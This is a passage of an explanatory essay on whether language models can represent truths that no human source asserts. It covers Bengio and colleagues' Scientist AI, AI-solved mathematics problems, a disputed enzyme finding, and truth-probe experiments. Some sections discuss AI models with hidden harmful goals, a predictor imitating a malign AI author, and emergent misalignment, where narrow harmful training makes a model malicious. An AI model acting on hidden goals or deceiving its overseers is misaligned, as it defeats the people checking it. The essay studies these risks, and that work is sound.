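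The formal results on accuracy don't settle the matter, because they describe the limit of unlimited data and computation. One of them concerns what the paper calls epistemic caution. At a level of 10%, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the target probability is below 90%, or below 5% when the target is above 10%. With enough training, the share of users' questions on which it fails this way approaches zero. This result follows in one step from the assumption that the Predictor's answers approach the target on those questions, so anyone who doubts the assumption has no independent reason to accept the result.

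Even a small share of failures could be concentrated in one kind of question. If one question in a thousand concerns a claim that nobody has asserted, a Predictor with a failure rate of 0.1% could get all of those questions wrong. Bengio and colleagues concede that rare overconfident answers may remain, and compare such answers to established theories that fail when tested under new conditions. The definition also doesn't count excessive doubt as a failure. A Predictor that gave the specialists' claim 60% instead of 98.5% would count as perfectly cautious, even though its answer would leave out most of what the evidence shows.

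Some claims, including moral ones, fall outside the guarantee. Bengio and colleagues record "torture is wrong" as something that a certain person said, which philosophers of every school can accept. If moral claims are true or false, the Predictor may estimate whether they are true, but nothing guarantees that it will be right.

### Knowledge that cannot be put into words

A system might also know something that its answers do not reveal. Bengio and colleagues say their design partly addresses this problem because it makes the system reason in sentences. The Explainer has to name the statements an answer relies on, the Predictor gives each a probability, and those probabilities determine the answer. An explanation that looks plausible but does not support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, which the training objective penalises.

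Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this covers only what the system can put into words, and that the network's hidden layers might contain deductions that never appear in an answer. Such a system can still be honest by their definition, because they call the Predictor honest if its answers approximate the posterior and no preference about the consequences affects them. Friedl and colleagues instead compare an answer with what the system itself holds to be most probable. Suppose an imperfectly trained Predictor gives X a probability of 80%, close to the target of 82%, while an internal state that combines the evidence badly puts X at 99%. The answer is honest by the definition Bengio and colleagues use, but it misreports what the system holds.

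Much of their paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm through hidden goals. Their theorem bounds the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with a similar loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot, and harm requires it to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

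A Predictor has to make only one error to fail to report that X is true, and by the same rough calculation, 1% of Predictors would make it. The theorem can therefore be correct and still offer no assurance about the answer to any particular question. Bengio and colleagues exclude isolated honest mistakes from what the theorem covers.

### Malign authors and forecasts that change events

The design does better against the dangers of prompting a predictor to write as a superhuman author. Hubinger and colleagues feared that the predictor would infer that a malign AI system was behind such a prompt and continue in its voice. The Predictor answers a factual question with a probability, so it has no author to imitate. It may still consider the hypothesis that a malign system produced some of its records, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it can do so without becoming malign, and they expect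 the hypothesis to appear in the Explainer's statements. They also assume that nobody has selected the training data to mislead. Someone who wrote most of the records on a subject could still distort the answers, although the Predictor would weigh each false record against other evidence.

The other danger was a forecast that comes true because people read it. Training on a fixed set of records gives the Predictor no reward for what its answers bring about. To make a forecast take account of its own effect, the program around the Predictor looks for a probability q that remains correct after publication:

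q = Q(y | x, someone publishes the forecast q)

Suppose that publishing a probability q that a share price will fall makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.5q. The only consistent forecast is q = 0.4. Other cases may have several consistent forecasts, or none. If there are several, the surrounding program chooses among them by rules that people can inspect, such as taking the one with the lowest risk of harm.

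### Tests of the design

Bengio and colleagues list several ways to test their assumptions. Researchers could ask matched pairs of questions, one about a claim and one about whether somebody would assert it, and see whether the answers differ when they should. They could check that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and that a statement and its negation receive consistent probabilities. They could also read samples from the Explainer to see whether it explains assertions by facts. None of these tests specifically covers claims that nobody has made. To test those, researchers could remove every assertion of a known fact from the records, leave the evidence for it in place, and then ask about it.

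The full design would not start from an existing language model, perhaps because such a model has already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment: further training a pretrained language model on converted records with the new objective. The results would be evidence about the approach, though imitation learned in the earlier training could affect them.

No results from a trained Predictor appear to have come out by late 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, mentioned proposed experiments but reported no findings from them. The research on LawZero's website includes a study of whether language models can recognize noise in their own activations, which is a different question. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the organization, partly for computing capacity,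 and LawZero (2026) described Scientist AI as still "being developed". Be Giant wrote in November that researchers were building it.

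## Whether AI results that no human had stated settle the question of expression

While researchers were still building Scientist AI, companies announced that their existing language models had reached results before any person had. Most of these results are in mathematics, where a valid proof settles a claim whoever or whatever wrote it.

### Sixty-eight open problems

In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Paul Erdős's problems, picked the 68 open conjectures he considered the most interesting and difficult. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, then gave them to five language models. Each model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A separate program confirmed that the proof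 was valid and proved exactly the statement the model had been given.

Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68. Two older OpenAI models and two from Anthropic solved none. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, raised Astra's total to five, at a computing cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
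|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

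Problem 74 is about colouring the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In the networks it covers, two colours are enough for any finite piece once a few lines are deleted. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grew with the size of the piece. Astra proved that three colours are enough if that number grows slowly enough.

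In both cases, the people who first thought about the question had leaned towards the wrong answer, and a model that imitated them would have repeated their mistake. The other three solutions depart less from what people had written, because mathematicians had already stated those claims as conjectures. But nobody had a proof, so nobody had good enough grounds to assert them.

The evidence suggests that Astra did not copy its solutions. For the 2026 test, Adamczewski and Bloom report that nobody knew a proof of any of the 68 conjectures in August, and the models worked without internet access. By contrast, when an OpenAI executive said in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, it had only found ten existing papers with the answers, according to *AI and Math State of the Art*. Bloom called the executive's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation." Astra's solutions may still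 recombine published techniques, and Adamczewski and Bloom say it is hard to judge how much in them is new. How new they are matters for mathematical credit, but it matters less for whether a model can go beyond its sources, since the specialists' claim X also comes from combining published findings.

### The release of 722 manuscripts

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved. Many of the new solutions came from a release that OpenAI announced on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed complete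 solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%. The claimed complete solutions come to about 234, or 6% of the problems given.

About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Human readers have to check the rest, and they soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* attributed them to a sign error that invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

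The best-supported of the major results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros still in question lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Until October, nobody had excluded them from any part of the strip except a narrowing sliver at its edge. The manuscript proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which rules out an eighth of the strip's width on each side. Leech and colleagues note that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. The mathematician Frank Calegari remarked that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the hypothesis, so it is very unlikely that any human source already contained it. However, the result did not come from the procedure OpenAI used for most of the other results, and people edited the paper for readability.

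Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so a person still has to judge whether that statement means what the paper claims. This is manageable for the zeta result, whose formal statement is nine lines long, but on 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the match for the release as a whole. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that its Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

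It is also unclear who posed some of the questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, because they were so specific or ran against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did more than Astra did with the Erdős problems, where a person had written down the claim and Astra had to establish whether it or its negation was true. The model would also have thought of the claim, as the Explainer must when no user thinks to ask about an unseen planet.

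### A disputed enzyme system

Outside mathematics, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported in September that Claude, the company's language model, had found a system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists had asked Claude to search DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude looked through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, as Goel reported in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026). One copy noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase in some viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme was already known, but Claude appeared to be the first to see the significance of the repeats and of a neighbouring protein.

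Human scientists ran the laboratory tests and found that the repeats produce a series of short RNAs. They don't yet know what the system does, and other scientists had not formally reviewed the paper.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years and had found the repeats and the protein more than a year earlier. The group had not published, but it had regularly used Claude for code and manuscripts and shared key findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier publication. Anthropic's chief executive acknowledged that a Stanford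 team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

If Mestre's dates are right, the finding is not superhuman knowledge, even if Claude had no help from his work, because at least one expert would have asserted it. But if Anthropic is right about the training, Claude reached a conclusion that it had not read anywhere. First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, deliberately creates this situation by testing AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In its second round, 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade.

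The enzyme search also differs from the specialists' case because the specialists' findings are in their papers, while Claude was reading DNA sequences that few people, if any, had examined closely. Some of its advantage may just have been that it could look at more sequences.

### Training on checked outcomes

The mathematical results refute the claim that language models can only repeat what people have said, but not the claim that a model trained only to predict human text would not state such results, because developers now train their models in other ways too.

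In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Neither step compares an answer with what a person would write. This process directly raises the average reward, which Zhang and colleagues used to measure a model's performance.

OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) described an early example, a language model that wrote proofs in Lean. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, the developers added each new proof the model found to its training data, which let it go on to harder problems.

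Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has learned two methods for a kind of problem. In 99% of attempts it uses the method most people prefer, which succeeds once in 1,000 tries. In the other 1% it uses a method that succeeds once in 20. If developers keep only the proofs that Lean accepts, the rarer method accounts for 34% of them. If they train the model to imitate those proofs and then filter its new attempts in the same way, that share rises to 96%. The model is still predicting text, but the author it predicts is now a filtered version of itself, with habits that no human mathematician has.

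This kind of filtering could also produce the author that earlier prompts could not, one who is bold on questions the model can settle and holds back on the rest. But it can do this directly only for questions that have a checker.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the models of 2026. OpenAI has used reinforcement learning in its reasoning models since o1 in 2024, so it very probably did so here. Its October announcement gives the average computing cost and summarises the model's reasoning for ten results, but does not describe the training. In September the company said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Neither statement makes clear whether the training rewarded valid proofs, agreement with known answers or something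 else.

### What the tools contributed

The Erdős test also let each model run code, pass subtasks to copies of itself, consult 476,000 mathematics papers and keep revising its proof until it passed the check or ran out of budget. The score therefore measures a long search with a reliable check at the end. With enough attempts, a pure predictor might pass such a check by luck.

But luck is a poor explanation for these results, because Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. The other four models had the same tools and solved nothing, so the tools alone were not enough. Adamczewski and Bloom also cite a test on other conjectures in which the library of papers and the ability to delegate did not affect accuracy.

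Something about Astra itself must have mattered, but it could have been better prediction, more reinforcement learning, or both. All five models in the test were finished products. A more informative experiment would give the same conjectures and checker to a model trained only to predict text, and compare it with the finished version. If the prediction-only model failed, the result would be hard to interpret, because such a model may be bad at using tools. If it regularly wrote valid new proofs without a checker to select them, that would be strong evidence that a model trained to predict human text can go beyond its sources.

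OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper in its October release came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. That would suggest much less searching than the Navier–Stokes solution, which took a large number of agents. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advised treating the claim as unverified until people could use the model and repeat the results. Even if the claim is true, a single agent can try and discard many ideas before it answers.

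### Claims that no checker reaches

Nearly all these successes involve checkable claims, partly because reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the answers, and partly because nobody can count a success without checking it. If a model had reached correct conclusions that nobody could confirm, they would not appear in any list of its achievements.

Checking a proof can take a great deal of work, even in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof about distances between points in the plane that took 1.2 million lines of Lean. By contrast, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 claim about waves, in October and had a Lean version the next day, according to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*. OpenAI also says that its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of physics,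 exists in the mathematicians' strict sense. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists is withholding it until they are convinced that it is correct. Outsiders can't check the claim for now, but it can be checked in principle, since a Lean proof with a clear statement would settle the matter.

In an uncheckable example, no amount of further work would help. Suppose a merchant ship disappeared in 1780 with everyone aboard. A model uses port registers, cargo prices, letters and the logs of other ships to estimate a 97% probability that the captain sank the ship deliberately. No historian has suggested this. The wreck has rotted away, and no witness left an account. A historian could read the model's reasons, but each is weak, and the estimate depends on weighing several thousand of them together. She would have no way to tell whether 97% was justified.

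A pure predictor continuing a history of the ship would probably write that her fate remains unknown. Reinforcement learning couldn't correct this directly, because no program could score the answer. Developers could train the model on ships whose wrecks divers later found, and hope that what it learned would carry over to ships that nobody will find.

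## What experiments with stand-ins for human sources show

To show that a probe detects truth rather than what a reliable writer would say, researchers need claims on which the two differ, and they need to know whether those claims are true. If somebody knows the answer, a reliable writer can assert it, so it isn't superhuman knowledge, but without a known answer nobody can score the probe.

Stand-in experiments avoid this by using a weaker source in place of humanity. The source is ignorant or wrong about certain questions, the model has better information, and the experimenters know the correct answers. They can then count how often the probe's output matches the truth rather than what the source would say.

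As with *TruthfulQA*, what we can conclude from the count depends on who else in the training text had the right answers. A probe that gives the right answer where an eighteenth-century physician was wrong may only be detecting the opinion of a present-day doctor. An experiment can separate truth from popular belief or from what one particular source says, but to resemble the real case it has to separate truth from what the best source available to the model says.

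### Alice and Bob

In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues published *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a critique of probes that learn without labels, such as contrast-consistent search. They proved that truth is not the only feature that can give a probe zero loss under that method, because any yes-or-no feature of a question can too. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every question that mentions a cat, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its loss would be zero because it is perfectly consistent and confident.

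Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues showed that contrast-consistent search does go wrong in this way. They took film reviews and added the opinion of a character called Alice, who said at random that a review was positive or negative. The method then tended to find Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. It could also pick up a meaningless word the researchers had added at random. They concluded that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent, and they expected future unsupervised methods to have the same trouble telling a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. The test with Alice measures whether a probe can separate the truth from one source's opinion, and Alice was a very poor source because she was only guessing.

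Labeled examples help a probe identify the truth even when a model's answers are wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. As an invented example, if AUROC was 1.0 in Alice's contexts and 0.2 in Bob's, a probe that recovered 75% of the gap would score 0.8.

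The test on harder questions imitates an important part of the real problem, because humans would also have to train a probe on questions they can answer and then apply it to questions they can't. But the researchers had trained the model to answer correctly as Alice, so a probe that detected what Alice would say would pass every test, including the one on harder questions. The experiment therefore distinguishes truth from what Bob would say, but not from what Alice, the best source the model has, would say. Superhuman knowledge has no source like Alice that a model could be trained to imitate.

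### Models that play people from the past

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) replaced Bob with historical figures. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a large model from Meta, play ten real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types of person, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each, they collected 120 false claims that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false ones on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They trained their truth probe on 800 true and 800 false plain statements.

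The probe gave false beliefs that people of the period held an average score of −1.10, slightly below the −0.97 for falsehoods nobody had believed. True claims that people of the time accepted scored +0.41. If the probe had been tracking what people of the period would say, it should have scored their false beliefs well above the other falsehoods.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a second probe to tell the old beliefs from the other falsehoods. It was right 95.2% of the time, so the network represents what an era believed. They then compared the directions of the two probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was −0.003, even closer to zero than the roughly 0.023 they expected from two random directions.

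This near-zero figure partly results from the design. Every claim used to train the second probe is false, so truth could not help it tell the two groups apart. Still, if the truth probe had been detecting the era's beliefs, the two directions should have been similar, and they weren't. The experiment separates truth from the popular belief of a past era and from what one historical person would say.

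The experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues doesn't separate truth from modern expert opinion. They asked another language model to write the old beliefs, and their instructions defined these claims as false by modern scientific or historical consensus, so a probe for modern consensus would have scored just as well. The matching test for our own time would need two groups of claims that modern experts regard in the same way, one group true and the other false, and nobody can label those groups today.

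Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether playing a character changes what the model represents as true. A prompt made Llama identify itself as the character in every answer they sampled, and fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers did so in 98.4% of cases. For comparison, they used Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains a model on a character's worldview, and emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious much more broadly. The table gives the results for Llama. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

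| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Model defends the claim when challenged | Model reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The false claims in the first two rows are the character's old beliefs. The shift in the last row is for claims such as denials of historical atrocities.)

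Light role-play thus changes a model's statements much more than the probe's scores, though it has some effect on the scores. When the prompt contained facts from the character's biography, the probe's scores for old beliefs fell 0.88 less, on its raw scale, than its scores for other falsehoods. But the difference was 0.67 with facts from other characters' biographies and 0.33 with neutral encyclopedia facts, so much of the effect came from something other than the particular character. A smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, showed the effect only with the character's own biography.

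The longer character training raises a harder problem because it also changed the direction that separates true statements from false ones. A probe retrained on the altered Llama gave lower scores to modern truths that the character's era had rejected, while the original probe did not show this clearly. Sturgeon and colleagues could resolve the disagreement by checking the model's answers, which denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. Two probes might also disagree about superhuman claims, but there would be no known correct answers for retraining either of them.

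Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, instead of belief. The near-zero similarity doesn't rule this out, since people today rarely write that the aether transmits light.

### What labels teach a probe

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether truth probes trained on simple affirmative statements, about subjects such as cities and animals, also work on the negated versions. With the weakest model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the probes did no better than guessing on any of the six topics. With the strongest, the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, they beat guessing on all six. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low bar. On one topic, probes scored perfectly on the trained network but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a network with random weights, so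 they were detecting something the network had learned in training.

The same kind of probe could also filter a model's answers to trivia questions. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered correctly 55.3% of the time. The probe accepted about 80% of its answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct. On a separate set of exam questions, wrong examples in the prompt barely affected the probes, which suggests that they weren't just responding to the other answers in the prompt.

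Trivia answers are in reference books, however, so these results don't distinguish truth from what the best available source says. Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truth, since models learn mainly by imitating human writing. They leave open how such probes would perform on systems that surpass people.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 models and found that common probes do not provide a reliable direction for truth that transfers between settings, and sometimes do worse than asking the model. They blame three assumptions: that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line, that the signal is at the last token of a statement, and that human labels show what the model has learned. They argue that a probe trained on human labels may pick up the labellers'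 choices.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method sorts statements into true, false and neither, where "neither" covers statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They found that models carry a distinct signal for these statements, and that models don't represent falsehood as simply the opposite of truth. A probe with only two categories must label the specialists' claim X true or false even if the network has never evaluated it, and a user could mistake the forced answer for knowledge. But X has three findings in its favour, unlike a claim about an invented city's location, which has no evidence for or against it. Their test therefore doesn't show which signal a network would carry for a claim like X, or whether the signal would change once the network had combined the findings.

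The probe expresses uncertainty through conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels. At a 90% setting, the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time, and a set such as {true, neither} means that the probe can't decide between those labels. The guarantee depends on the new statements being of the same general kind as the labelled ones used for calibration. Nobody can check this for claims that nobody can label.

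Another source of error is the form in which a model has to answer. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones while the model was answering the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" The probe's AUROC was 0.815, but it fell to 0.650 when they changed the last word of the question to "incorrect", although the proposed answers were the same.

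They corrected the probe by recording a model's activations for the same input under two different instructions and subtracting one from the other. Since only the instruction has changed, the difference mostly reflects how the model must express its answer. Over many inputs, these differences lie mainly along a few directions, typically about eight. If w is the direction of the original probe and the columns of a matrix E are these few directions, the corrected probe is

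(I − EEᵀ)w,

which is w with its part along each of them removed. On the reworded question the corrected probe scored 0.802. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the correction raised the score under a negated question from 0.504 to 0.827, and for judging whether a response is safe, from 0.480 to 0.891.

Jang and colleagues' method finds the few directions without labels, but the original probe was trained on benchmark labels, and they also used benchmark labels to score the result. The method separates a judgment from the format of the answer. A human simulator's judgment also stays the same when the format changes, so the corrected probe would recover it just as well as a judgment of what is true.

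Jang and colleagues did not try the same subtraction on sources. Researchers could do this by asking about one claim in the voices of a physicist, a priest and a schoolchild, then removing the directions that vary with the speaker. What remained might represent the truth of the claim or whatever all the speakers take for granted.

### Models whose reading stops at a certain date

In all these experiments, the training text included writing by people who stated the truth. Experimenters can exclude such writing by training a model only on text from before a discovery. If a model were trained on nothing later than 1930, the best source available to it would be an expert of 1930, but the experimenters would know the answers to questions that were open then. This is the closest match to the real case, because the truth differs from what the best available source would say.

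Several such models now exist. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They suggest testing whether it can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers or the 1942 xerography patent. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. Their announcement gives no results from such tests.

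In a smaller experiment, Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. The models did far worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly with size. Their correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples. For instance, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. No author in its training text could have written that line, but the prompt supplied nearly all of it.

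Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising almost 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A similar project, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), used 2,344 events and found that surprise began to rise around each model's cutoff date.

Such measurements mainly show whether a model has read about a period. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a Classical Chinese model whose training text stops at 1840, points out that they need care even for that, because surprise at accounts of later years also rose for models trained on older text without that cutoff. The training collection of one of those models included the work used in the test.

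Measuring foresight would require comparing true claims about the future with false ones that sounded equally plausible at the time. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison, but for events within the period their model's training data covered. They trained a model of 318 million parameters on Classical Chinese alone, with no further training to make it helpful or cautious. Its average perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was 31.3 on 92 real events, 74.7 on 92 invented ones, and 132.8 on 92 in which a real person at a real event does something fictional, as when the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying.

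The model's writing didn't reflect this difference. Phrases such as "this foolish minister does not know" appeared in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions and only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues call the gap between these rates suggestive, because it comes from successive snapshots of a single training run. In the training texts, officials use these phrases out of politeness before giving a confident answer, and the model copied the custom. This is good evidence that a pure predictor's hedges follow the habits of the people who wrote its training texts, as in the specialists' case.

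The experiment is weaker evidence that the model represents truth, because perplexity is calculated from the probabilities the model gives to text and so measures how likely a writer is to produce a sentence. Chen and colleagues found that the complete real prompts hardly ever occurred in the training text, but parts of them did. The phrase for one general's march occurred 40 times, while the phrase for an invented campaign against the Arab Empire never did. The experiment separates recorded history from invention. If the chroniclers had all recorded the same false event, the model would presumably have given it low perplexity too.

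Date-limited models can also pick up information from after their cutoff dates. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation, and the current one has picked up details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Later text can get in through wrong catalogue dates or a modern editor's introduction to an old book, and modern software can insert modern facts when it transcribes scanned pages. Because of such leaks, a model could appear to have discovered something it had only copied. One way to look for leaks is to ask the model about later events, but *A Language Model from 1913* notes that this works only if the model can recall earlier events. Otherwise, its failure to recall later ones isn't evidence that nothing leaked.

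GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, is the effort most directly aimed at discovery. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, which describes one version, its makers trained it on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, then on physics texts, and then with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes another version, says that the standard base model includes some text from after 1900, which is why a stricter version exists. If a version trained with reinforcement learning produced a twentieth-century idea, researchers would have to find out whether the idea came from predicting old text, from the reward, or from post-1900 text in the training data.

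Experimenters can also use the cutoff dates of ordinary models. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on research problems drawn from 30 papers and compared their performance on papers published before and after each model's cutoff. The agents did worse on the later papers, so some of their success on the earlier ones probably came from memory. But some of the cutoff dates are estimates, and at least one of the models dates from January 2025, well before the systems that solved open problems in mathematics. The test also measures only what agents produce, so it can't show whether a model represented a result that it failed to state.

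### How far success against a weak source carries

The experiments so far show that a network can represent whether a claim is true, or something that closely follows its truth, separately from what the network writes and from what a given character would say. This removes one reason for pessimism, because if probes had always returned the speaker's opinion, there would be little hope of using them to find anything more reliable.

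Whether a probe could detect superhuman knowledge depends on how the network computes the feature that the probe reads. If the network evaluates claims against the evidence it has, the feature could extend to claims that nobody has made. If it has instead learned which claims informed writers accept, the feature would have no basis for judging claims that those writers haven't addressed. Probes succeed on harder questions, and in stronger models they transfer to negated statements. These results are only weak evidence that the network evaluates claims, because informed writers also get hard questions right and handle negation correctly.

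A stronger stand-in would not help if the training text still included someone more knowledgeable, but researchers could tell the two explanations apart using a date-limited model, trained only on text up to 1930. They would train a probe on claims that experts of 1930 firmly accepted or rejected, then test it on pairs of claims that were unsettled in 1930, where later research confirmed one and refuted the other. A probe for expert opinion should pick the true claim about half the time. With 200 pairs, guessing gives about 100 right answers, and the chance of 120 or more is roughly 0.3%. The researchers would have to pair claims that people in 1930 found equally plausible, since experts often lean toward the right answer before they commit to it. They would also have to choose claims for which the evidence was already in print by then.

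A good score on this test would be the best evidence yet that a predictor of human text can represent a truth that none of its sources would assert. A bad score would be less informative, because talkie is a small model by current standards and may have failed to combine the evidence. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

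Even a perfect score would cover only claims that people later managed to settle, so a feature that represents what future experts will say would also pass. To imitate questions that no one can investigate, experimenters could withhold a measurement from everyone whose writing the model is trained on. For example, they could record the sunshine at a weather station, keep the record private, and train a model on the station's temperatures and rainfall and on reports by people who never saw the sky there. They could then check the probe against the private record. The people who wrote the reports could not have checked the answer, but the experimenters would still need an instrument to measure the sunshine.

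## Whether human checking can guarantee honesty about what humans do not know

The sunshine experiment works because somebody keeps a private record of the answers. No such record exists when people ask a system about things nobody has measured. They can still reward it for correctly answering questions whose answers they know, and hope that it will be equally honest about everything else. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, used an imaginary diamond to work out how this could fail.

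### The guarded diamond

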